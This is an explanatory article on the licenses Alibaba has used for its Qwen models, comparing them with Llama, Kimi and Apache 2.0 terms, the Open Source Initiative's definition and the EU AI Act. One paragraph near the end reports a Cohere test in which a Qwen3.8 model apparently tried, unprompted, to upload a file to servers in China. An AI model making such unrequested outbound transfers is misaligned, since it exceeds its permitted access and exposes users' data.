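# Alibaba's Qwen Licenses: From the Tongyi Qianwen License to Apache 2.0

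## What did Qwen's own licenses allow and forbid?

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Alibaba's cloud division released the first two, Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat, on August 3, 2023. They were smaller versions of Tongyi Qianwen, a language model the division had introduced that April (TechNode, 2023). By August 2026, Alibaba had released more than 460 downloadable models, and other developers had made over 300,000 derivatives of them, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

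People who download a model mainly get its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. There are usually billions of them, and the "7B" in a model's name means about seven billion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers call a model whose weights can be downloaded open-weight. A closed model stays on its maker's servers, and customers can use it only as a hosted service.

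Copyright, patents and other rights may restrict copying, altering or selling a model's weights, though lawyers still dispute how far copyright covers them. A license is the document in which the owner gives permission and sets conditions. Alibaba wrote its own licenses for the first Qwen models and revised them in 2024. By then it had begun moving most of the family to Apache 2.0, a standard license from 2004.

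### The Tongyi Qianwen License of 2023

Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023) binds anyone who clicks to agree or who uses or distributes any part of the model. Section 2 grants a worldwide, royalty-free license to use, copy, distribute and modify the "Materials", which include the weights, the code for running and training the model, and the documentation. The license is non-transferable, so one company cannot assign its permission to another. Users own the modifications they make, provided they keep to the agreement.

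Much of the wording comes from two earlier licenses. Meta had released Llama 2, its own downloadable language model, sixteen days earlier. The grant and the clauses on lawsuits and on training other models match those in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* almost word for word. The rules on redistribution and the definitions of "source" and "object" form follow Apache 2.0.

The redistribution rules in section 3 are light. A developer who passes on the model or a modified version must include a copy of the agreement, mark the files it changed, and keep a one-sentence copyright notice in a text file named "Notice". The developer may add its own terms for the modified version, but only if the use and distribution of that version still comply with Alibaba's terms. A company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned Qwen therefore receives Alibaba's conditions with it.

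Section 4 requires a commercial user whose "product or service has more than 100 million monthly active users" to request a license from Alibaba Cloud. Monthly active users are the distinct people who use a product in a month. The commercial user may not exercise any rights under the agreement without express authorization, and the agreement does not require Alibaba Cloud to grant the request.

Meta set its threshold at 700 million users, seven times Alibaba's, but the method of counting matters at least as much as the number. Llama 2's count covers only the calendar month before the model's release, which Fortune (2023) identified as June 2023. A company that was under 700 million that month could grow to a billion users the next year and keep its license. Alibaba's clause names no date, uses the present tense, and offers no grace period. A product that adopts Qwen at 10 million users and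 passes 100 million three years later therefore appears to need permission from that point on, when replacing the model may be expensive.

On other points Alibaba's clause is looser, or at least less clear. Meta counts the users of everything that a licensee and its affiliates offer, while Alibaba counts those of "your product or service", in the singular, and does not mention affiliates. A company with three separate apps of 60 million users each therefore seems to stay below Alibaba's threshold. But Alibaba Cloud's press release, which Thailand4 reposted, instead promised free use to "companies with fewer than 100 million monthly active users", which could put the same company over it. The license also does not specify that the product must contain Qwen, although that is the natural reading. Alibaba's text has no equivalent of Meta's exemption for anyone who receives Llama 2 inside another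 licensee's finished product.

Alibaba's own instructions added to the uncertainty. The license requires a request only above 100 million users, but in the README of Qwen's 2023 code repository, Alibaba asked commercial users of three models to fill out a form "to apply" and did not mention this threshold.

Section 5b forbids using the model "or any output therefrom to improve any other large language model", with an exception for Tongyi Qianwen and its derivatives. A developer may have Qwen write 50,000 worked answers and use them to fine-tune Qwen, but not Llama. The ban has no user threshold or commercial condition, so it applies to a doctoral student as much as to a company. It does not cover image generators or speech recognizers, because they are not language models. The word "improve" fits an existing model better than one trained from scratch, but a lab would be unwise to rely on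 that. Llama 2's clause uses the same verb, and Meta interprets it in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* as a bar on training any other AI model.

Under section 6c, a user loses every license under the agreement if they sue Alibaba Cloud "or any entity" over a claim that the model or its output infringes their intellectual property. The licenses end on the day the suit begins, and a counterclaim has the same effect. For example, a publisher that uses Qwen to index its archive loses the right to run that index if it sues a rival whose Qwen-based chatbot reproduces its articles, even though it has made no claim against Alibaba.

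Under the indemnity in section 7d, if a third party brings a claim against Alibaba Cloud that arises from, or merely relates to, a user's use or distribution of the model, the user must defend Alibaba Cloud and bear the cost. The indemnity has no cap and applies whether or not the user was at fault. Section 7b also disclaims any warranty that the model is free of infringement. A small company thus takes on a risk it has little means of judging, since it did not choose the training data. Llama 2's license contains the same indemnity.

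Alibaba Cloud may end the agreement if a user breaches any term. The user must then delete the model, but the indemnity remains in force. Section 9 places disputes under Chinese law and gives exclusive jurisdiction to the courts of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. Meta's equivalent clause names California, so a company in Berlin or São Paulo would face a foreign court under either license.

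### The research licenses

Some models came with stricter terms. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen Research License Agreement*, dated November 30, 2023, grants the same rights to copy, modify and distribute, but "for non-commercial purposes only". It has no 100-million-user threshold, so anyone who wants to use the model commercially must request a license.

The agreement defines "non-commercial" as "for research or evaluation purposes only", which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A volunteer who runs a free homework helper on such a model is neither doing research nor evaluating the model. Under Section 9a, the volunteer would need a separate license from Alibaba Cloud, as would anyone whose use the agreement does not expressly allow. A company may test the model to decide whether it wants a separate license, but it may not put the model into a product while it waits for Alibaba Cloud's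 answer.

Section 4b keeps the ban on improving other language models. This affects researchers more than most companies, since training one model on another's output is a common research method. The clauses on lawsuits, indemnity and the Hangzhou courts also remain.

Users did not always know which terms applied. According to the repository for Qwen1.5, the next generation of models, commercial use required no request, but the license on the 1.8-billion-parameter model allowed only non-commercial use. In *License clarity, please*, computerdarren asked which was right. A member of the Qwen team replied that each model's own license applies, and that commercial use of this model required a separate license.

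A second research license, for Qwen's 3-billion-parameter coding model, followed on September 19, 2024. It keeps the non-commercial limit and its definition, but replaces the ban on improving other models with an attribution requirement. Alibaba added the same requirement to its main license that day.

### The Qwen License of 2024

That revision renamed the main license. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024) keeps the 100-million threshold, the lawsuit clause, the indemnity and the choice of law. The important change is in section 5b, which now lets a developer use Qwen or its output to "create, train, fine-tune, or improve" another AI model. A developer who distributes that model or makes it available must prominently display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation.

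For a lab that trains its own models, the 2024 license replaces a ban with a labeling requirement, and a model that never leaves the lab needs no label. The new clause is slightly stricter for some other users. The 2023 ban covered only other language models and exempted derivatives of Qwen, while the 2024 requirement covers any AI model, including a fine-tuned version of Qwen. A company that fine-tunes Qwen and distributes the result must therefore label it, which the earlier license did not require. The revision also extends the redistribution conditions, which had covered only copies and derivative works, to products and services that contain the model.

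Meta had made a similar change two months before. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows the new rule, which requires a developer who trains a model on Llama's output and releases it to put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name. Alibaba's list of verbs, and its condition that the model be "distributed or made available", are nearly identical to Meta's. Alibaba's requirement is milder because the developer can meet it with a line in the documentation and is free to choose the model's name.

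### The same terms beside Apache 2.0

Apache 2.0 is a general software license that Alibaba did not write and cannot adjust. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright license and an express license to any patents that the work necessarily infringes. It permits commercial use at any scale. Alibaba's largest model of August 2026 instead has a custom license with a revenue condition, according to eWeek's article on the release of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model.

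| | Tongyi Qianwen License (2023) | Research licenses (2023 and 2024) | Qwen License (2024) | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Free up to the threshold | Only with a separate license | Free up to the threshold | Free |
| User threshold | 100 million monthly active users | None, since all commercial use needs a license | 100 million monthly active users | None |
| Training other models | Forbidden for other language models | 2023: forbidden for other language models. 2024: allowed for non-commercial purposes, with a label on released models | Allowed, with a label on released models | No rule |
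| Attribution when passing on the model | Copy of the license, marks on changed files, Notice file | The same | The same | Copy of the license, marks on changed files, existing notices |
| Patents | No separate grant; general license under Alibaba Cloud's rights | The same | The same | Express grant |
| Termination | On breach, or if the user sues anyone over infringement by the model or its output | The same | The same | A patent suit over the work ends the patent license only |
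| Governing law | China, Hangzhou courts | The same | The same | None named |

Under Apache 2.0's termination clause, the publisher from the earlier example could sue its rival for copyright infringement and still keep using Qwen. It would lose its patent license only if it filed a patent suit over the model, and even then it would keep its copyright license. Apache 2.0 also has no general indemnity. A company has to protect the model's developer only from claims that result from a warranty or similar promise the company chose to offer its own customers.

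None of Alibaba's licenses from 2023 and 2024 lists prohibited harmful uses. Llama 2's license does, through an Acceptable Use Policy that bans, among other things, military applications, malware, disinformation and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid. The same company could have used Qwen for this without breaking the Tongyi Qianwen License. The nearest equivalent in Alibaba's licenses is a sentence in the export control clause requiring users to comply with applicable laws. The move to Apache 2.0 therefore did not lift any ban on weapons work or disinformation. Alibaba did give up the contractual power to terminate the agreement for unlawful use, which is a breach of its own licenses. Under Apache 2.0, users must still obey the law, but the license itself does not require them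 to.

### Three users under four sets of terms

Suppose a startup with 2 million users sells a writing assistant that runs on a fine-tuned Qwen model on the startup's own servers. Under the Tongyi Qianwen License, it pays nothing and needs no permission, but it must indemnify Alibaba Cloud and would have to answer any dispute in Hangzhou. Either research license would let it build and evaluate a prototype, but it would need a separate license before the first sale. The Qwen License leaves it in the same position as the 2023 Tongyi Qianwen License, but also requires the assistant's documentation to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". Under Apache 2.0, it has almost no obligations while the model stays on its servers. If it later ships the weights inside a desktop program, it must include the license and the notices.

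An app with 150 million users that earns money from advertising needs Alibaba Cloud's express authorization under both the 2023 and the 2024 license. This apparently applies whether the app had that many users when it adopted Qwen or grew to that size afterwards. Alibaba Cloud could set a price or refuse. The research licenses also require a request, regardless of the app's size. Llama 2's license would have let the same app proceed without asking, as long as its owner and affiliates together had no more than 700 million users in June 2023. Under Apache 2.0, the app has the same rights as the startup.

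The last user is a lab that trains its own language model on a million answers written by Qwen. The Tongyi Qianwen License forbids this even if the lab has no customers, and section 5b mentions no way to request an exception. The 2023 research license also forbids it. Its 2024 successor permits it for research if any model the lab releases carries the label. Under that license, a lab that plans to sell the model needs a separate license, because generating the training data would be a commercial use of Qwen. The Qwen License allows the lab to train a model for sale, up to the 100-million threshold, if the model carries the label. Apache 2.0 has no rule about output, so the lab may train on the answers and sell the resulting model without mentioning Qwen. If the lab also starts from Qwen's weights, its model is a derivative work, and any copy it distributes must include the notices.

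## Which Qwen models moved to Apache 2.0, and which did not?

Alibaba first released Qwen models under Apache 2.0 in June 2024, with the Qwen2 generation. It left older models under their existing licenses and has chosen terms for each new model separately, so two sizes from one release can have different terms. The table covers the main downloadable language models and Qwen2.5-VL, a separate series for images and text. A "T" in a model's name stands for trillions of parameters. In a name such as 235B-A22B, the first number is the total parameter count and the second is the number of parameters active for any one word or word fragment.

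| Date | Release | Apache 2.0 | Other licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to November 2023 | Qwen | None | 7B, 14B, 72B: Tongyi Qianwen License. 1.8B: Tongyi Qianwen Research License |
| February 2024 | Qwen1.5, first six sizes | None | 7B, 14B, 72B: Tongyi Qianwen License. 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B: Tongyi Qianwen Research License |
| June 2024 | Qwen2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B | 72B: Tongyi Qianwen License |
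| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 3B: Qwen Research License. 72B: Qwen License |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL (images and text) | 7B | 3B: Qwen Research License. 72B: Qwen License |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | All eight, from 0.6B to 235B-A22B | None |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next | 80B-A3B | None |
| February and March 2026 | Qwen3.5 | All eight, from 0.8B to 397B-A17B | None |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6 | 27B, 35B-A3B | None |
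| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 | 27B | 2.4T-A95B: Qwen3.8-Max License. Flash-Next, 125B-A6B: Qwen Community License |
| December 2026 | Qwen4 | 35B-A3B | None |

Alibaba released four of Qwen2's five sizes under Apache 2.0. The largest, 72B, kept the 2023 license, including the 100-million-user threshold and the ban on using the model to improve other language models. Three months later, Alibaba released Qwen2.5's 72B model under the revised Qwen License, which lifted that ban, and the 3B model under a research license.

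With Qwen2.5-VL, a developer's rights depended on the model's size. Developers may test the 3B model but need a separate license before selling a product built on it. The 7B model has no such condition, while the 72B model is again subject to the user threshold. Alibaba added a 32B version under Apache 2.0 in March 2025.

These exceptions ended with Qwen3. The hardware vendor D-Central lists all eight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, including the 235B flagship, which is more than three times the size of the 72B models that Alibaba had not released under that license.

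Qwen's release list dates the eight Qwen3.5 models to between February 16 and March 2, 2026, and the two Qwen3.6 models to April. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) gives Apache 2.0 as the license for the versions before Qwen3.8. Both series were therefore released under Apache 2.0, but the largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters and the largest Qwen3.6 model has 35 billion. The list contains no Qwen3.7 models.

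### Alibaba's reasons

When it announced Qwen2, the Qwen team said it made the change because it expected greater openness to speed up applications and commercial use of the models around the world. This is plausible given the older terms. A company's lawyers probably know Apache 2.0 already, whereas under the Tongyi Qianwen License the company has to accept an uncapped indemnity and the jurisdiction of the courts of Hangzhou.

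According to Yicai's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), the new model announced in December 2026 is also free for developers, research institutions and companies anywhere to download, deploy and use commercially.

Alibaba also earns money when people use Qwen on its servers. The model card for the largest Qwen3.8 model recommends the hosted service for "streamlined integration" and directs users who do not want to maintain their own infrastructure to Qwen Cloud. Free weights can bring customers to that business, since a company that has built its product around a small Qwen model can move to a larger hosted one with little rework. eWeek interprets the Apache 2.0 license on the 27B model as a customer acquisition tool, though Alibaba's stated reason in 2024 was adoption.

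Alibaba named the 3B and 72B exceptions in its Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 announcements but didn't explain them, so any explanation is conjecture. The 72B models were the largest downloadable models in their generations, and Alibaba may have wanted some control over how very large companies used them. A 3B model is small enough to run on a phone, and Alibaba may have seen phone makers as paying customers. But a phone maker could have used the 1.5B model under Apache 2.0 instead, which weakens this guess.

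Neither guess explains why Alibaba dropped both exceptions with Qwen3. The company may no longer have needed to restrict its downloadable models, because it had begun to sell a stronger one that nobody could download.

### The Max line

Alibaba uses the name "Max" for its top models. The line began in January 2025 with Qwen2.5-Max. For the next year and a half, Alibaba offered these models only through its chat app and its API, which lets other software send requests to a hosted model. This history comes from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

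At first, the closed line did little to weaken the open one. Qwen3's flagship of April 2025 was downloadable and newer than Qwen2.5-Max. That September, Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba Cloud called "our largest and most capable model to date", without releasing its weights, so developers who wanted the best Qwen model had to pay for hosted access. Alibaba also kept the weights of later top-tier models closed, including those of Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from the same newsletter.

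Other Chinese labs were meanwhile competing to lead in open-weight models. In July 2026, the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest and best-performing open-weight model. Days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It made the hosted version available on August 2 and released weights on August 12 under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The timing suggests that Alibaba was responding to Moonshot, although the model card mentions only the "widespread community adoption" of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6.

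The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max accepts only text, while the hosted version also accepts images and video and, according to Alibaba's press release, can rebuild a website's front end from one screenshot. The downloadable version also lacks the hosted version's built-in tools and its option to answer without first writing out reasoning. The smaller 27B model, released two days later under Apache 2.0, does accept images and video, so a developer who needs both image input and the right to run the model on private servers has to use the smaller model.

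Reports also differ on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the million-token window among the missing features. According to the model card, the native window is 262,144 tokens, but users can extend it to about 1.01 million. The hosted version has the longer window by default, while anyone running the weights has to set it up.

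### The terms of the Qwen3.8-Max License

According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the license on these weights resembles the short, permissive MIT software license but adds conditions for large users. A product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit the model.

The heavier condition applies to businesses that offer "model as a service", which means hosting the model for other companies to use, or "AI work assistants". eWeek reports that such a business needs a separate license once its aggregate revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. The hosting company Vercel tells its customers that the license has to come from Alibaba Cloud. Internal use is exempt, as are certain single-purpose tools and AI tools outside productivity work. Forkast found no geographic restrictions.

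These conditions are quite different from those in Alibaba's 2023 and 2024 licenses. The threshold is still 100 million users, but a company that passes it no longer has to ask for permission. The advertising-funded app with 150 million users, which needs Alibaba Cloud's authorization under the Qwen License, only has to credit the model under the Qwen3.8-Max License. But a hosting company with $60 million in revenue and few individual users could operate under the Qwen License and can't under the new one.

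Alibaba probably made the change because few companies have the hardware to serve 2.4 trillion parameters. Most developers who want the open version will therefore rent it from a host, and a large host competes directly with Alibaba's own service, which charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The revenue condition lets Alibaba negotiate with the largest of these competitors while leaving small ones alone.

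TNW reported on August 7, before the release, that Alibaba wanted to charge its largest commercial users, and *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (TNW, 2026) cites that report. The reported license terms include no price or fixed share of revenue. They require a company to obtain a separate license, and any payment would be set in that agreement.

eWeek draws too broad a conclusion from this when it predicts that any truly successful enterprise will eventually have to pay. By its own account of the terms, the $50 million limit concerns only model hosting and work assistants. An insurer with $10 billion in revenue could use the model to sort its claims and owe Alibaba nothing.

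### The Kimi precedent

Moonshot had used both conditions first. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the license of its Kimi K2.5 model, which was the MIT license with one added clause. The clause required products with more than 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" on their interface. Alibaba's attribution condition has the same two thresholds.

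Moonshot added a condition on hosting companies to its license for Kimi K3. The clause quoted by Willison (2026) on July 27 requires a separate agreement if a "Model as a Service" business and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any consecutive 12 months. Alibaba's license followed about two weeks later with the same structure but a $50 million threshold. A host with $35 million in revenue would need Moonshot's agreement to offer Kimi K3 but would not need Alibaba's to offer Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Alibaba's condition also covers work assistants, which the clause quoted by Willison does not mention.

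### A stricter license for a smaller model

In late August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early version of the design it planned to use for Qwen4. According to SemiAnalysis, the stated purpose was to give developers time to prepare. The model has 125 billion main parameters, plus a lookup table of 51 billion more. Alibaba released it under another license, the Qwen Community License 1.0.

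This license is about a page long. It has no indemnity clause, doesn't specify which courts hear disputes, and sets no rule on training other models, so in those respects it is much less demanding than the licenses of 2023 and 2024. It does require users to obey the law and respect other people's intellectual property. Its attribution clause has the usual thresholds of 100 million users and $20 million a month, and requires the model's name to appear prominently on the product's interface.

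The condition on hosts and work assistants has no revenue threshold. If a company or any of its affiliates runs either kind of business, it needs a separate license before using the model "for any commercial purpose". For example, two people who sell a coding assistant that runs on another developer's model would apparently need Alibaba's permission to use Flash-Next in a recipe app, even if the coding assistant earned $500 a month. They could still use Flash-Next internally, as long as no third party gets access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities.

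The definitions limit the condition somewhat. "Model as a Service" means giving others access to a language model in a way that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. A company that only passes requests on to models hosted elsewhere does not count. An "AI Work Assistant" is an independent product designed mainly for coding or office work. This excludes translation tools, as well as assistants that are one feature of a product with another main purpose. A spreadsheet company might not benefit from the exemption for features, because its product's main purpose may be office productivity.

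The license text uses Alibaba's own products as examples. Qoder and QwenWork, its coding and office products, count as work assistants, but its Taobao shopping assistant does not. These examples are the clearest evidence of what Alibaba wants to protect. A company may use the model to compete with Alibaba in online shopping without a separate license, but needs one to compete in AI coding tools.

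The exemptions closely match those that eWeek reports for the Qwen3.8-Max License, and the two licenses probably share much of their wording. However, Forkast describes model hosting under the Max license as access where the provider keeps control over inputs or parameters, while the Community License's definition depends on the customer's control. If Forkast were right, an ordinary chatbot whose owner sets all the instructions might count as model hosting, and the $50 million condition would apply far more broadly.

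### Was this a retreat from Apache 2.0?

Alibaba had never released a Max model under Apache 2.0, so Forkast's claim that it was "abandoning the permissive Apache 2.0 license" with Qwen3.8-Max is wrong for the Max line. The weights of Qwen3.7-Max were not available on any terms. Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max-class model that a company could run on its own servers, modify, and use without sending its customers' data to Alibaba. The lack of image input reduces this benefit but does not eliminate it.

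The claim is stronger when comparing the largest downloadable model in each generation. In April 2025 that was Qwen3's 235B model, and in February 2026 it was Qwen3.5's 397B model. Hosts could offer either one regardless of their revenue. By August 2026, the largest model came with conditions. However, it was about six times the size of the previous one, and Alibaba did not withdraw the older model or change its license, so developers kept the rights they already had.

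Flash-Next is better evidence of a retreat. Qwen3.5 had included a 122-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0. Six months later, Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters, came with a condition on hosting companies of every size. One user opened a discussion on Qwen's page for the model with the question "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?"

Qwen4 included both open-weight and API-only models. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alibaba unveiled Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026, and offered it only through its cloud API. In August, Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max ten days after the hosted version. Qwen4-Max's weights were still unavailable after eighteen days, so releasing weights had not become standard practice for the Max models.

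On December 4, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first downloadable Qwen4 model. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local deployment and coding. The model uses the new design that Flash-Next previewed, but Qwen's page lists its license as Apache 2.0, without Flash-Next's conditions. According to Faisal, the Qwen team says more open models in the series are coming.

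A model's size predicts its license better than its generation does. Every model in the table that Alibaba has released under Apache 2.0 since April 2026 has 27 or 35 billion main parameters. Alibaba released the larger Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-Max with conditions, and it has not released the weights of Qwen3.7-Max or Qwen4-Max. As recently as February 2026, though, it released a new Qwen model with 397 billion parameters under Apache 2.0.

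## Does an Apache 2.0 license make Qwen open source?

Apache 2.0 is an open-source license, but releasing a Qwen model under it does not necessarily make the model open source. A model depends on its training data and training code, and the license does not give anyone access to files that Alibaba never published. The usual authority on whether licenses and models are open source is the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software and approves licenses that meet it.

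### The license

Under the Initiative's Open Source Definition, a license may not discriminate against persons or groups or restrict use in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. All of Alibaba's own licenses break at least one of these rules. The 100-million-user threshold in the 2023 and 2024 licenses treats large companies differently from small ones. The research licenses prohibit commercial use, and the 2023 ban on improving other language models rules out one kind of engineering work. The two custom licenses of August 2026 single out model hosts and makers of work assistants.

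A license that required even one company to ask for permission would not be open source. Apache 2.0 has no such condition, and the Open Source Initiative approved it long ago.

### The data and the code

In 2024 the Initiative published a second definition, for AI systems. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make this possible, the developer must release three things:

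- **Data information:** enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This includes a complete description of all training data, and lists of the data that others can download or buy, with where to get it.
- **Code:** the complete source code for filtering the data and for training and running the system.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, under terms the Initiative approves.

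The definition doesn't require a developer to publish data it has no right to share, such as medical records, but the developer must describe that data. If the developer calls only the weights open source, the definition still requires it to provide the code and data information behind them.

Other developers' models have failed this test despite having an open license. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that supports open-source offices in companies and public bodies, list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the systems that don't comply. Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, as IBM did with Granite. The slides list OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, as an example of open-source AI.

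The best evidence of how much Alibaba discloses about Qwen is the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gives each company one point for every listed fact it adequately discloses. The score does not measure a model's quality or safety. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which relies mostly on the Qwen3 technical report, gives Alibaba 3 of 20 points for training data and 6 of 34 for the whole process of building the model, which also covers computing power, staff and cost.

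Alibaba earned one of its three points for data by disclosing the size of the training set, about 36 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). It earned the other two by naming the models that produced synthetic training data and explaining what each was for. For example, it used Qwen2.5-VL to extract text from PDF documents and Qwen2.5-Math to generate mathematical material. The researchers found no information about specific public datasets, web crawlers or licensed sources. Alibaba scored zero on the item that requires the same two lists of obtainable data as the Open Source Initiative's definition.

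Qwen3 also scored zero for training code because Alibaba had released none. The index is less strict than the Initiative here, since it accepts code that differs from what the company used internally. Qwen3 therefore meets the 2024 definition for its weights but not for its data or code, so "open-weight" is the accurate term.

### Does the missing data matter?

Many people call Qwen open source anyway. The headlines of Faisal's and Yicai's articles on Qwen4-35B-A3B both described the release as open-sourcing.

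There is a practical case for this usage. A startup that fine-tunes Qwen on a few thousand examples to answer questions about Portuguese tax law needs the weights and a license that lets it sell the result. It would gain little from a description of the 36 trillion training tokens, because it could never afford to train on them. All Things Open, a publication for open-source developers, adds that training data is not really like source code. Developers compile source code's explicit instructions directly into a program, while data shapes a model only indirectly, through patterns.

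But some kinds of work do need the data. A researcher can't easily tell whether a test question was in Qwen3's training set, or retrain the model without a disputed group of books. Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects that Qwen3 supports, including Occitan, but doesn't say how much text it used in each. If the model were bad at Occitan, nobody outside the company could check whether too little training text was the reason.

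This is why supporters of the 2024 definition think "open source" is misleading when the developer withholds data information. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* lists Mozilla, the research lab EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineering team among those who endorsed it. EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, said that the definition "supports the needs of independent machine learning researchers". Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* describes a general consensus that data, code and parameters are the key elements of an AI system, but this isn't a consensus that developers must disclose all three. Capacity Media expected objections from companies that release models but keep their training data secret. Listing their sources could help these companies' competitors and invite copyright suits.

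An Apache 2.0 license is enough for most businesses, but that doesn't make the model open source, because the term has long implied that outsiders can study how something was made. Calling Qwen3 "open-weight, under Apache 2.0" gives the startup all the information it needs without misleading the researcher.

### Risks that a license can't control

Another objection is to releasing the weights at all. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release for download, at least initially. A company that hosts a model can block a user or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it.

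Stricter license terms would do little about this, because the prospect of a lawsuit in Hangzhou is unlikely to deter someone who is already writing malware. The objection therefore applies as much to Qwen3.8-Max, which has a custom license, as to any model under Apache 2.0.

The Open Source Initiative replies that open-source AI provides information that auditors need and speeds up safety research. This argument is stronger for OLMo than for Qwen, because auditors who have only the weights can test how a model behaves but have trouble tracing that behavior to its cause.

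Without Qwen's training data, it is hard to tell why a model does something unexpected. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Cohere's Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Cohere competes with Alibaba, the behavior was rare, and a company that runs the weights on its own servers can block outgoing connections. Still, someone may have trained the model to do this, or it may have learned to do it from ordinary code that uploads files to Chinese cloud storage.

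### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the term "open source" has legal consequences. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts providers of general-purpose models from some duties if the models are under a "free and open-source licence". These providers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on their models, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

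To qualify, the provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act doesn't require training code or a full description of the data, so its test is much easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory because an open license may reveal little about training data.

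The guidelines are strict about the license itself. They list terms that disqualify a model:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use
- a need for additional licensing above a certain number of users
- separate commercial licenses for specific uses.

At least one of these applies to every custom license Alibaba has put on a Qwen model. The "Built with Qwen" label alone would be acceptable, because the Commission allows attribution requirements. TNW made a similar point about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose license matters under the Act, rather than its new architecture.

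Providers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model, which the Commission says includes charging only users above a certain scale. Optional paid services don't count as charging for the model, even if one is a premium version with more advanced features. Alibaba should therefore be able to sell access to Qwen4-Max and keep the exemption for Qwen4-35B-A3B.

The Commission is more permissive than the Initiative in letting a license restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory. A version of Apache 2.0 with a narrow ban on weapons work could thus count as open source under the Commission's guidelines, but not under the Initiative's definition, which requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose".

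The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules on high-risk systems. *EU AI Act News* (Mayer Brown, 2026), a law firm's update, restates the open-source exemption and mentions no change to it. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes the same exemption that September.

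Enforcement did change in 2026. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office is already investigating whether providers have published their training summaries, as AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* notes. An Apache 2.0 license doesn't exempt Alibaba from publishing one.

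Providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, into compliance. This deadline should apply to the original Qwen3 models of April 2025, but not to Qwen3-Next or anything later.

The exemption disadvantages European companies that build on Qwen, because Alibaba owes them less documentation. These companies rarely take on a model provider's duties themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if they modify a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

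### How close is Qwen to the compute threshold?

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model does so if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations) to train it. The provider of such a model has all the ordinary duties, whatever the license, and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

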